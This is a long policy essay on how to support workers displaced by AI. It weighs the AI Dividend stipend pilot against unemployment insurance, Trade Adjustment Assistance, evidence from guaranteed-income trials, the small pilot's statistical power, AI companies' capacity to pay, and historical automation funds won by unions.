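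Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the study, described blaming AI for the gap as a flawed diagnosis. The Argument points out that the decline began immediately after ChatGPT's release, before companies had worked out how to use it, which is a good reason to doubt that AI caused the early part of the gap.

The later part is harder to dismiss, because the gap was 15% in July 2025 and kept widening, long after interest rates had peaked. It also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They present their results as descriptive and do not claim to have measured how much of the gap AI caused.

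France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

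The latest US jobs figures are weak but do not suggest mass displacement. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November instead of adding the 90,000 forecasters had expected, but unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

If AI is already hurting workers, the clearest signs are among young people whom companies aren't hiring. This is a problem for both sides of the argument, because these people would struggle to prove to an AI fund that AI was the reason, and existing unemployment insurance mostly doesn't cover them.

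### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The United States has spent 60 years trying to base help for workers on why they lost their jobs. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962 for people who lost work to imports. Together with unemployment insurance, it could pay up to 75% of a worker's old wage for a year, and for another 26 weeks if the worker was in training.

To qualify, workers had to show that trade agreements had increased imports and that these imports were the major cause of their job loss. At first, no one qualified. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and after that the number of workers who qualified depended heavily on who administered the rules.

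| Period | Use of Trade Adjustment Assistance |
|---|---|
| First six years or so | 26 applications, none approved |
| 1975 to 1981 | 1.3 million workers certified |
| 1980 | Nearly 700,000 workers certified, with 81% of claims approved |
| 1981 and 1982 | Under 15% of claims approved |
| 2004 to 2006 | About 130,000 workers covered a year |
| Fiscal year 2010 | About 280,000 workers certified |
| 2022 | Programme lapsed |

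The approval rate fell after 1980, when the Reagan administration became stricter about claims, even though imports were still putting people out of work.

The programme also missed most of the people it was meant for. Competition from China may have eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. At 130,000 workers a year, the programme would have covered 390,000 people in three years, about a fifth of the jobs lost. Fewer than 50,000 a year entered training, and those who got help often waited months or years for it.

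For workers who got into TAA, the evidence is more favourable than the programme's reputation suggests. The research firm Mathematica reported in 2012 that participants had roughly caught up with other unemployed workers after four years. But they earned so little while training that Mathematica put the programme's net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. Its researchers acknowledged that four years might be too short to see the full benefit and that the Great Recession might have distorted the results.

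The economist Benjamin Hyman found a more favourable result in 2018 with 20 years of census data. Some government investigators approved far more petitions than others in the same industry, so he could compare workers whose cases went to lenient investigators with those whose cases went to strict ones. Workers who retrained through TAA gave up about $10,000 in income during training but earned about $50,000 more over ten years. This is stronger evidence than Mathematica's because luck largely determined which investigator a worker got.

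Hyman's method worked only because investigators so often disagreed about whether imports had caused job losses. Investigators certifying AI job losses would probably disagree even more, because customs officials count imports, but nobody keeps a similar record of the work AI does inside a company.

TAA's wage insurance for workers over 50 also did well. Hyman and two colleagues compared people just above and below the age cutoff. Eligible workers earned $18,000 more over four years, and the scheme brought in more government revenue than it cost. Congress could offer the same insurance to people who lose their jobs for any reason, though results for workers around 50 may not hold for 25-year-olds.

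Congress let TAA lapse in 2022, and it now serves only workers who had already been approved. The programme often depended on the politics of trade deals, and lawmakers lost interest in it when those deals fell out of favour. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, from October 2026, warns that a stand-alone AI programme would also be vulnerable whenever Congress had to reauthorise it. A programme that any worker might need has more people to defend it.

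A programme specifically for workers displaced by AI could still have a political advantage. Yotam Margalit, a political scientist, found that in the 2004 election, voters punished the governing party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was larger where the government had rejected more TAA applicants. If voters come to see AI layoffs the same way, a visible AI programme might reduce the backlash, but only if it approved applicants.

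Equitable Growth's history suggests a way to do that. Congress could list high-risk occupations and automatically approve anyone who lost a job in one of them, so the call-centre worker would no longer need to prove anything. But the list would also cover older customer service workers, whose employment has stayed fairly stable or grown, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. And a secretary whose occupation wasn't listed would get nothing, even if AI had obviously replaced her.

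### Insurance that doesn't depend on a forecast

In *Resilient by Design*, the economist Marinescu (2025) proposes two programmes. AI Adjustment Insurance, intended for temporary disruption, would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. A Digital Dividend, financed by a tax on the digital sector, would pay everyone a small amount, and the government could raise the payment if work became permanently scarce across the economy.

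Only the second programme doesn't require workers to prove why they lost their jobs. Under the first, the programmer would still have to show that he lost his job because of AI. If he couldn't, he would get only ordinary unemployment insurance and the small dividend. Congress could fix this by opening the longer benefits to anyone who had been out of work long enough. That would keep most of what is good about Marinescu's design, but would cost more.

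AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) goes further towards a separate system. Employees, freelancers and gig workers would all have to join, and companies that used AI heavily would pay more. This would cover people whom unemployment insurance leaves out, but the essay does not explain how a freelancer would prove that AI was to blame. That would be hard for a copywriter, for example, because clients usually just stop sending work.

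Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes in *Solidarity Insurance for AI* that unions run a revamped system of jobless benefits and retraining. The AI Dividend already combines money, training and labour organising in a similar way, though What We Will isn't a union.

The case for general insurance doesn't depend on predicting how bad AI job losses will be. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of these losses does not excuse failing to adopt policies that can help workers today. Better unemployment benefits would help in an ordinary recession even if AI layoffs never came.

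### The people insurance leaves out

This does little for people whom unemployment insurance excludes now. States finance it through payroll taxes on employers, so freelancers and other self-employed people usually can't claim it. About 16.5 million Americans were self-employed in 2025, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*. Applicants also generally need about 12 months of earnings, which rules out most new graduates. In most states, benefits run out after about six months, but some of the AI Dividend's first recipients had been looking for work for more than a year.

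The AI Dividend accepts all these people. To rely on unemployment insurance instead, they would have to wait for Congress to change it.

Congress has done so before. During the pandemic it quickly but temporarily extended benefits to self-employed and gig workers, and the share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose as high as 88%. The share varied by state, from 90% in California to 25% in Florida. Equitable Growth also describes a jobseeker's allowance, a modest weekly payment for people who are looking for work but don't qualify for unemployment insurance. It would cover the graduate with no offers without anyone having to guess whether AI was responsible.

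The gaps in unemployment insurance are a good reason to cover more people, but a weak reason to require that AI caused the job loss. Suppose one freelance copywriter loses her clients to AI and another loses hers because two magazines close. Unemployment insurance covers neither, and the AI Dividend can help only the first.

That is defensible for a charity with about 50 places. It has to choose somehow, and it is asking AI companies for money on the grounds that their products caused harm. If staff misjudge an applicant, the mistake costs at most $12,000, which still goes to someone struggling to find work. A national programme would have to judge hundreds of thousands of such doubtful cases and handle appeals from the people it rejected.

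But AI companies would pay very little towards general insurance. An AI company with 5,000 employees pays unemployment tax on only those 5,000 people, however many jobs its products replace elsewhere. Unless Congress also passed a levy on AI, other employers would pay most of the cost.

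## Does $1,000 a month help people who have lost work?

The best American trials suggest that monthly cash makes life somewhat easier, especially in the first year, but does not get people into work sooner or into better jobs. None focused on people who had just lost a job to AI, and few offered training along with the money, so they are only a rough guide to the AI Dividend's likely effects.

Cities and charities launched more than 100 guaranteed income pilots in about six years, and the headlines about them conflict. One, quoted in Landry's *Guaranteed Income Pilots* (2024), was that no-strings cash "leaves the poor worse off". The pilots also vary widely. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) based a review of them on a Stanford list that includes any programme making regular, unconditional cash payments. Pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area alone have ranged from 13 to 600 participants. A few individual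 trials are therefore more useful than an average of them all.

| Programme | Recipients | Comparison group | Payment | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, Texas and Illinois | 1,000 people | 2,000 people who got $50 a month | $1,000 a month | Three years, 2020 to 2023 |
| Compton Pledge | 695 households | 1,402 households | About $500 a month on average | Two years, 2021 to 2023 |
| Stockton | 125 people | 200 people | $500 a month | Two years, 2019 to 2021 |
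| United Way Bay Area | 100 people | 100 people | $18,000 in all, mostly at $1,000 a month | 18 months for most, 2024 to 2026 |

### The study that Sam Altman helped fund

In 2016, Altman offered to fund an experiment on basic income. He wanted to know whether people with a regular check would "sit around and play video games" or create new things, according to Ludden (2024), *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid*. The nonprofit OpenResearch organised the study, and payments to both groups totalled $39.6 million. Altman and OpenAI were among the funders. Research grants, including some from the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, helped pay for data collection and analysis, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study*.

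Participants were between 21 and 40, and their household incomes averaged about $29,900 before the study. The researchers randomly chose who would get $1,000 a month, and 96% of participants answered the final main survey. Pathways to Work, a US government site that grades research on employment programmes, rates the design "High".

The latest version of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) found that recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely than the control group to have a job and worked 1.3 fewer hours a week. Excluding the payments, their incomes were about $1,800 a year lower, or roughly 5%.

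Press reports in 2024 gave a smaller fall in employment, about 2 percentage points. The surveys alone still show a similar fall of 2.3 points, while employers' records show 6.6 points. The 4.1 figure combines the surveys and the records. The records miss some contract and gig work, but the researchers found no sign that recipients had moved into it.

These falls are all relative to the control group. Sara Kimberlin, who directs Stanford's Center on Poverty and Inequality, pointed out in Scientific American's *Basic Income Gives Money without Strings. Here’s How People Spend It* that employment and hours rose in both groups as the economy recovered from the pandemic. The increases were smaller among people who got $1,000 a month.

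Recipients' partners also cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did. The researchers' preferred estimate is that household income, excluding the payments, fell by $3,200 a year. Each recipient got $11,400 a year more in payments than a control group member, so the household was still about $8,200 a year better off.

The extra money reduced recipients' stress and made their access to food more secure in the first year, but those gains then faded. Recipients reported spending about $284 a month more than the control group, nearly half of it on everyday goods and services.

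Recipients spent very little of the money on training. They spent $44 a month more on education, health care and children combined, and were not significantly more likely to complete a degree. People in their 20s may have studied a little more, but the estimate is too uncertain to rely on. The payments did not measurably reduce barriers to work such as a lack of transport or childcare.

### A longer search or less work?

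A fall in working hours isn't enough to tell whether $1,000 a month has helped someone. Suppose a laid-off programmer would have taken a warehouse job in March because her rent was due. With the money, she can turn it down and keep looking until she gets a programming job in June. She works three months less that year but is better off. If she instead stops looking and takes the same warehouse job in June, her hours fall by the same amount.

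To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what people did while out of work and what job they eventually got. OpenResearch collected data on both.

Recipients' spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months. Recipients were more likely to be looking for a job and to have applied for one, but they sent about 0.8 fewer applications in three months than the control group's 5.5. They could have been choosier or trying less hard, but they applied for much the same jobs as the control group, which counts against choosiness. In time diaries kept on their phones, recipients spent no more time searching for jobs and used most of the time they gained for leisure.

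Vivalt and colleagues also found no overall improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs across 35 measures, including pay, benefits, stability and treatment by the boss. Recipients earned 13 cents an hour less on average, and the data rule out an average gain of more than 58 cents.

So the fall in hours mostly meant less work. The data can't entirely rule out that the longer search made up for the lost pay, because the delay was so short that a small raise would be enough. Someone who earns $3,000 a month loses $2,400 by starting work 0.8 months later. A raise of 58 cents an hour in a full-time job is worth about $1,200 a year, which would recover that loss in two years. The best estimate shows no such raise, but there could have been a small one that the data didn't detect.

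The money also made a large difference for a few people, which the averages don't show. Ludden describes a woman who could afford to take a pay cut for a job with room to advance and later earned close to six figures, a rare outcome. A single father in the same study asked his restaurant to cut his hours so he could be with his four-year-old son. This counts as less work in the data, but it may have been a very good use of the money.

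### Altman's change of mind

Altman wrote in 2016 that some kind of national payment would probably be needed as technology eliminated jobs, but he has since lost enthusiasm for UBI. In a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Theo Von, he said that people would need agency as well as money, and that he would want an ownership share in what AI creates. Mureithi likewise describes him as proposing that people own a share of the productivity AI generates. According to Gizmodo, Dario Amodei has called UBI "better than nothing" but would prefer a society where "everyone can contribute".

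Neither objection depends on the results of Altman's study. Even if every recipient had found a better job, the monthly checks would not have given them a stake in AI companies. Both men are also talking about permanent payments to everyone, so a stipend that ends within a year and comes with help finding work should bother them much less.

### Compton and Stockton

The Compton Pledge is the programme most relevant to the AI Dividend's organisers, because the Fund for Guaranteed Income helped run it with money from private donors. The Fund delivered 99.9% of the payments successfully, but their effects were mixed.

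*Household Responses to Guaranteed Income* (Balakrishnan, Chan and colleagues, 2024) surveyed households 18 months after the payments began and found no significant overall change in employment or hours. But people who had worked less than 20 hours a week at the start were 13 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. Single mothers may have worked about six more hours a week, though this result was exploratory and only borderline significant.

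Recipients' household income, excluding the payments, was $333 a month lower than the control group's. The payments averaged $450 a month in the households analysed, but total income was only $92 higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Recipients also spent $302 a month less. They may have been paying off debt, since they owed $2,190 less on average, but that estimate is also uncertain.

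Recipients felt more secure in their housing, mainly because they thought eviction was less likely. Their food security, financial security and psychological well-being did not improve significantly. Job search and training were not among the trial's 14 main outcomes. Only 51% of households answered the survey. The rate was similar in both groups, but the people who answered may not have been typical.

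Balakrishnan and colleagues report that the final analysis of Stockton's results found no effect on labour supply. The first-year results looked better. The share of recipients with full-time jobs rose from 28% to 40%, compared with a rise from 32% to 37% in the comparison group. Advocates often cite this as evidence that cash helps people find work, but with so few people, a seven-point difference between the two increases can easily arise by chance.

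Stockton's recipients had better health and steadier incomes before the pandemic. The comparison group's incomes swung about one and a half times as much, according to the Economic Security Project's *Guaranteed Income Policy Briefs*. Most of the benefits faded after the pandemic began. Researchers also lost touch with many people in both groups, and the remaining positive trends were not statistically significant, according to KQED's *Study Shows Limits of Stockton's Guaranteed Income Program During Pandemic*.

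### The Bay Area payments

In October 2026 the New York Times published a story about Bay Area residents who had received roughly $1,300 a month for a year. Google helped pay for the programme, the reporter Eli Tan said in Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026). Google's worker pledge this year was for training in the skilled trades, but it has evidently also been willing to fund unconditional cash.

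According to California Sun's *Universal income eases burdens in Santa Cruz // Captivating tribal celebration on Alcatraz* (2026), the story followed three people who had previously been homeless. One of them, Mikole Weeks, paid for her toddler's swimming lessons and enrolled in community college. She also supported her mother and sister, who moved in with her and slept on the couch and an air mattress. Tan said that such payments bought "little things that really don't show up anywhere in economic data".

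That may be true, but Weeks might have gone to college anyway, and the coverage reports no measured effects on employment, hours, job search, training, income or hardship.

A separate Bay Area programme did have a comparison group. United Way Bay Area's *From Pilot to Policy* (2026) describes 100 people, chosen by lottery, who got $3,000 up front, then $1,000 a month for a year, and smaller payments for six months after that. They could also get free financial coaching, so the programme is one of the closest matches to the AI Dividend's mix of cash and services.

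Over 12 months, the recipients' median savings rose from $480 to $2,500, while the comparison group's rose from $798 to $1,000. United Way detected no difference in income, debt or credit. One recipient said the cash let them finish a fire academy, but the preliminary results do not show whether recipients as a whole did more training or found more work.

### Would displaced workers respond in the same way?

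Most of these recipients were poor, and many already had jobs, including 58% of those in the OpenResearch study when it began. People with jobs could respond to the money by cutting their hours or quitting, which an unemployed programmer can't do. About 420 of the people who got $1,000 a month were out of work when they enrolled, and their results would be a better guide to the AI Dividend. But the main results combine them with people who had jobs, and the separate estimates are by income, education, age and sex.

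Those estimates are mixed for a laid-off tech worker. People with a bachelor's degree reduced their work less than people without one, but people in their 20s and people above the poverty line reduced it more. All these differences are uncertain.

The AI Dividend's short duration probably helps. The OpenResearch payments had larger effects on work as the study went on, and recipients stepped up their job search as the end approached. Someone with six to 12 months of support has to think about the end almost immediately. The support would also come during the period when OpenResearch's recipients had the clearest relief from stress and hunger.

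Cash may also do more for people in the middle of a crisis. The Economic Security Project's *Guaranteed Income* (2026) argues that long-run averages overlook this. Its examples include a 41% reduction in parole violations among people recently released from prison, and a fall in homelessness from 13% to 1% among young people leaving foster care in New York. The second figure compares the same group before and after receiving the money, so some of them might have found housing without it. Still, the argument applies more to the AI Dividend participants who face homelessness than to a programmer with savings and a working spouse.

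The stipend's effect on employment also depends on the job market. Employers were raising wages quickly for low-paid workers during much of the OpenResearch study. Suppose instead that AI has left 150 graduates competing for 81 jobs. If one of them uses the stipend to wait another month, someone else takes the job, and total employment stays the same. But the stipend doesn't create more jobs, however hard the graduates search.

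The organisers could also accidentally weaken the incentive to work if they stopped paying participants who found jobs. A participant who took a job at $3,000 a month would then be only $2,000 a month better off. OpenResearch's recipients kept their $1,000 if they found a job, while people normally lose unemployment benefits when they return to work. Vivalt and colleagues think this may partly explain why the OpenResearch payments lengthened unemployment less than extra unemployment benefits typically do. It is unclear from the AI Dividend's published terms whether its payments stop when a participant finds work.

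### Cash combined with retraining

Chris Hughes, a Facebook co-founder who helped start the Economic Security Project, which supports basic income, told Ludden he hoped people would conclude that guaranteed income "will not work alone".

The best evidence on combining cash with training is still Benjamin Hyman's study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, in which participants earned about $50,000 more over ten years. That result is far more encouraging than any from the cash trials, and it comes from the relevant group, workers who had lost a job and needed a new one.

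Trade Adjustment Assistance gave participants income support and training together, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from the cash. It also paid for formal courses and could support people for longer than the AI Dividend does.

Another trial offers some support for Kaitlin Cort's belief in personal mentoring. Fortson and colleagues (2017), in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, studied federal job centres whose clients included laid-off workers. One-to-one help from staff raised earnings over 30 months, but access to funding for training did not clearly add to the gain. However, the staff were helping people plan a job search, not teaching them to build AI tools.

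Retraining also tends to look bad at first. The workers in Hyman's study lost income while they trained and gained only later. If the AI Dividend's training works the same way, a survey after one year could find participants earning less than similar people who took the first job they could get.

### What a pilot of 50 people can detect

The pilot aims to "retrain and upskill" people who are struggling to find work, according to *Tech Organizers Are Piloting a Basic Income Program for AI Job Losses* (2026). An obvious test is whether more of them find jobs than would have without the pilot.

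Suppose the organisers follow 50 recipients and 50 similar people who don't get the money, and half of the second group finds work within a year. Luck affects that number, much as it affects the number of heads in 50 coin tosses. The average is 25, but anything from 21 to 29 would be unremarkable. The typical error is about 7 percentage points for each group. For the difference between the groups it is 10 points:

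√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) = 0.10

Researchers usually treat a difference as real only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Here that means a difference of at least 1.96 × 10, or 19.6 points. But if the programme's true effect were exactly 19.6 points, the measured result would fall below that threshold by chance half the time. For an 80% chance of reaching the threshold, the true effect must be another 0.84 × 10, or 8.4 points, larger.

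The organisers could reliably detect an effect only if about 39 of the 50 recipients found work, compared with 25 of the 50 others, a difference of 28 percentage points.

| People in each group | Smallest effect the study would reliably detect | Share of recipients who would need to find work if half of the others do |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 points | 90% |
| 50 | 28 points | 78% |
| 100 | 20 points | 70% |
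| 250 | 12.5 points | 62.5% |
| 2,300 | 4 points | 54% |

The fourth row shows what the $3 million target would allow if the organisers could also find 250 people for comparison. Five times as many people would make the study only a little more than twice as precise, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of people.

Even 12.5 points is much larger than the effect OpenResearch found, which was a fall in employment of about 4 points. To detect an effect of that size in a simple comparison, the AI Dividend would need about 2,300 recipients, whose stipends would cost nearly $28 million. Adjusting for factors such as age and past earnings, as Vivalt and colleagues did, would reduce the number needed somewhat, but a study of 50 people would still be too small.

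In the first row, only half the participants answer the final survey, as in Compton. A study that began with 50 people in each group would then miss most effects smaller than 40 points.

A small study could detect large effects on hardship. United Way found a difference in savings with 100 people in each group. It found no difference in income, but that is much weaker evidence because a study of that size would miss a modest change.

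### What the organisers plan to measure

The AI Dividend appears to have no comparison group. Staff accept eligible applicants "on a rolling basis", according to passages of Merchant's article that porcoesphino copied out, and none of the published accounts mentions a lottery. If 30 of the 50 recipients found work, no one could tell how many would have found it without the programme.

The organisers have not published a list of what they will measure, or said how long they will follow people through 2027. For the OpenResearch study, Vivalt and her colleagues published a plan that set out the design and the employment outcomes they would examine. Such a plan makes it harder to search through dozens of results afterwards and announce only the good ones.

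A useful evaluation of the AI Dividend would track employment, hours, pay, job applications, completed training, missed rent payments and whether people had enough to eat. The first recipients' year of payments ends in early 2027, so a survey 18 months after the payments began would take place around September 2027. By then, some recipients should have been in new jobs long enough to say whether the jobs are good.

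The people laid off by Oracle, most of whom get help without a stipend, would be a poor comparison group for the paid participants. Many had worked at Oracle for years, while some of the paid participants have never had a software job.

A lottery would work better and need not cost much. United Way offers each person in its comparison group $100 per survey, or $500 for all five. At that rate, following 50 people would cost $25,000, about as much as two people's stipends for a year. It's too late to draw lots for the first 50 places, but the organisers could do so for another 200 if an AI company paid for them.

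## Can company money be large and lasting enough?

An AI company could easily afford the AI Dividend's whole $3 million target. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Spread evenly over the quarter, that is $3 million about every 23 minutes.

Despite its revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. Its costs included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching the shares its employees donate. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The charges were more than 600 times the AI Dividend's $3 million target, so another $3 million would barely change the accounts.

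Supporting everyone who might have lost a job to AI would cost far more. The table shows the cost of paying larger groups the full stipend for a year, excluding running costs.

| Who would get $12,000 | People | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Dividend's target group | 250 | $3 million |
| Job cuts that US employers blamed on AI, January to November 2026 | 142,393 | $1.7 billion |
| Job cuts they have blamed on AI since 2023 | 214,218 | $2.6 billion |
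| All job cuts they announced, January to November 2026 | 692,510 | $8.3 billion |
| Extra jobless people if unemployment rose from 4% to 10% | About 10 million | $122 billion |

The layoff figures are Challenger, Gray & Christmas's counts of announced cuts. Some announced cuts never turn into lost jobs (Human Resources Director, *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May*, 2026). The last row assumes a labour force of 170 million.

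The cash and grant programmes that AI companies and their partners announced in 2026 total at most $1.3 billion. If all that money went on stipends, it could support nearly 110,000 people for a year, about three-quarters of the number in the second row. The donors have other plans for most of it, however. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million alone would cover about 20,800 people.

Shares could pay for much more. Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). At that price, the 5% stake it plans to put in its Public Benefit Fund would be worth about $65 billion. Selling a twentieth of the stake each year would raise $3.25 billion, enough for 270,000 people. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, but Anthropic's fund will be an LLC,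 so it could pay out nothing.

The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth twice as much in 2025, but most of its money has other uses. It has made an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", according to EconoTimes. That is 100 times its pledge on the economy.

The same article cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, that donors connected with OpenAI and Anthropic intend to give between $37 billion and $100 billion a year. The high figure assumes that the companies double in value and that funders spend 15% of their money each year. But even 5% of the low figure would cover everyone in the table's second row. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, was more skeptical and called the plans "all so abstract".

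The companies and their donors have enough money to support the people whose layoffs employers now blame on AI, but they could not do the same during mass unemployment. Anthropic's whole $65 billion stake would pay 10 million people for about six months. Its value might rise a great deal if AI were replacing that many workers, but the fund would need shares worth about $2.4 trillion to pay them by selling a twentieth each year.

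### The musicians who made record companies pay

Whether the money lasts depends on what obliges companies to keep paying. In the past, several American industries paid into funds for workers replaced by machines, and the oldest of these funds still exists.

In the 1920s and 1930s, recorded sound replaced many American musicians in cinemas and radio stations. On August 1, 1942, their union, the American Federation of Musicians, stopped members from making records. Its president, James Petrillo, later offered to end the strike if the record companies paid a royalty to help unemployed musicians. Mars (2016), in *The Silence Was Deafening*, calls this approach novel because Petrillo asked employers to share responsibility for unemployment caused by new technology.

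Decca gave in first, in September 1943, because it had too few recordings in reserve to survive a long strike. It agreed to pay 2.5% of its gross sales into a union fund, according to a history by the Music Performance Trust Fund (2022), the fund's successor. RCA and Columbia refused until November 1944, by which time they were losing market share to the companies that had signed. Because the strike hurt the companies that held out, those that paid had less reason than usual to worry about rivals that didn't.

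The fund collected about $4.5 million by 1947, roughly $75 million in today's money, and paid wages to 45,000 musicians, an average of $100 each, or perhaps $1,700 today. Much of the money paid for free concerts in parks, schools and hospitals, so the fund was closer to a jobs programme than to the AI Dividend's stipend.

Congress then made the arrangement illegal. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 barred employers from paying unions directly, with exceptions for jointly run benefit funds. Mars says lawmakers feared what the union might do with so much money. After another strike, which lasted most of 1948, the companies agreed to pay into an independent body, the Music Performance Trust Fund. Its first trustee was Samuel Rosenbaum, a lawyer and banker whose wife played the harp in the Philadelphia Orchestra and belonged to the union. Both sides trusted him, according to Wolf, in *Who Paid for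 All those Free Concerts…?*

The companies owed more as they sold more, without anyone having to ask them for another donation. Sales of the records covered by the royalty grew from $150.6 million in 1949 to $178 million in 1954, according to Variety (1956).

In Allegro's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), the session guitarist Jay Berliner calls Petrillo the enemy of the musicians who made the records. Those musicians lost more than two years of recording work in the first strike alone, and then the royalties went mostly to other people, many of whom earned their living outside music. Berliner quotes a complaint in a 1956 *Reader's Digest* article that the trust had split $2.08 million among 179,000 beneficiaries, an average of $11.60 each.

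That average is probably misleading. Variety reported that the trust paid for 179,000 *jobs* in 1955, at more than 23,000 performances. A musician who played at ten of them would have filled ten jobs and earned about $116. Even that would be only about $1,400 today, too little to live on for long.

The recording musicians had a better complaint, because Petrillo had also sent some of their wage increases to the trust, so musicians who still had work were partly funding it. They sued the union and set up a rival one. In 1961 the Federation agreed that half of the record companies' payments would go to the people who played on the records.

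Petrillo's deal with the television networks went wrong in another way. From 1951, producers had to pay 5% of a show's budget to the trust before they could hire any musicians. By 1955, according to Berliner, 80% of those shows used recorded music from overseas. Because the fee applied only when producers hired musicians, it led most of them to use recordings instead. A levy on AI sales would avoid this problem because, like the record royalty, it would charge companies for selling the technology that replaces workers.

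The trust has lasted more than 75 years. In its *MPTF Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), the Music Performance Trust Fund expects "stable signatory revenue", meaning steady payments from the companies that signed. But the trust has become much smaller. It paid out $2.08 million in 1955, or about $25 million in today's money. In a scholarship announcement, the Music Performance Trust Fund (2025) describes $148,000 as less than 3% of its yearly grants, which suggests they now total around $5 million.

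### Meatpackers and dockworkers

In 1959 the meatpacking company Armour agreed, in a two-year contract with two unions, to set up a $500,000 fund to retrain and relocate workers who lost their jobs to automation. Armour paid in one cent for every 100 pounds of meat it shipped until it reached the limit. The contract also raised wages, according to Time, and several other meatpackers followed Armour's lead.

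Half a million dollars in 1959 would be more than $5 million today, so Armour, a single meatpacker, promised more than the AI Dividend hopes to pay out in its first year. A committee of managers and union members, chaired by an outsider, ran the fund. Its records from 1959 to 1970, held at the University of Wisconsin–Madison Libraries, describe its work with people laid off when plants closed in Kansas City and Omaha. George Shultz, who later became US secretary of state, was co-chairman for six of those years. The committee could help workers after a closure, but Armour still decided which plants to close.

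The biggest of these deals was on the Pacific docks. In 1960 the longshoremen's union let employers bring in machines and drop old work rules, and in return the employers agreed to pay about $29 million over five and a half years. The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement paid for early retirement and guaranteed fully registered dockworkers a minimum weekly income if machines left them short of work. It did not cover men without full registration, who were the easiest to do without.

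Cargo grew so fast that nobody needed the income guarantee. When the agreement ended in 1966, the registered men divided the unused money among themselves. A second agreement lasted until 1971, when the dockworkers began a long strike.

| Fund | What employers paid | Who benefited | How long it lasted | How workers won it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musicians' union fund | 2.5% of record sales, about $4.5 million in all | 45,000 musicians, largely through free concerts | 1943 to 1947 | Strike |
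| Music Performance Trust Fund | A royalty on record sales | Musicians playing free concerts, and from 1961 those who made the records | 1948 to now | Strike |
| Armour automation fund | One cent per 100 pounds shipped, up to $500,000 | Meatpacking workers who lost their jobs | 1959 to about 1970 | Union contract |
| Pacific docks agreement | About $5 million a year | Fully registered dockworkers | 1960 to 1971 | Union contract |

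Unions won all of this money by bargaining, so these funds are poor evidence that voluntary gifts last. Record companies were also paying for musicians they needed in the studio, and shipping companies for permission to use machines. In both cases the union could have refused, which would have cost the companies a great deal.

The AI Dividend's recipients have much less to bargain with than the musicians did. They can't go on strike, because they have lost their jobs, and most never worked for an AI company. Oracle could refuse to negotiate with its former employees as a group because it no longer needed their work. The organisers can offer AI companies goodwill, useful research and perhaps a little less public anger. These are worth something, but a company can do without them far more easily than Decca could do without musicians.

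### The 2019 housing pledges

Technology companies have made large voluntary promises before. In 2019, when many Californians blamed them for rising rents, Google and Facebook each pledged $1 billion for housing and Apple pledged $2.5 billion.

Little of this was money the companies planned to give away. Three-quarters of Google's pledge was the value of its own land, which it would make available for housing instead of offices, and the rest was an investment fund for developers. Most of Apple's pledge was $1 billion in financing for affordable housing and $1 billion to help first-time buyers with mortgages. Apple set aside $50 million, or 2% of the total, to help people who were homeless or at risk of it.

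The companies kept some of these promises. Apple said in July 2021 that it had already put more than $1 billion to use. But in November 2023 Google and the developer Lendlease ended their agreement to build up to 15,000 homes and several new office districts on Google's land, citing market conditions. Google could still pursue housing under another plan, but people who needed homes would have to wait for it.

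A land or loan pledge can cost a company much less than its headline figure, because the company keeps the land's value or gets the loan repaid. Recipients don't repay stipends. It is therefore worth checking how much of any new pledge the company won't get back. That share is higher for the research grants and fellowships of 2026 than for most of the housing money.

The housing pledges also depended on the companies' own plans. Google had a reason to build homes while it was building offices next to them. An AI company's interest in displaced workers could fade in the same way if the public stopped worrying about layoffs, even while the layoffs continued.

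### What happens when the shares fall

Anthropic sold its shares for $83 each in November. They closed the first day at just over $97, while the main US stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026)). The following week the shares fell as low as $73.85. On November 30 they closed at $106.45, their highest price yet (AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026)).

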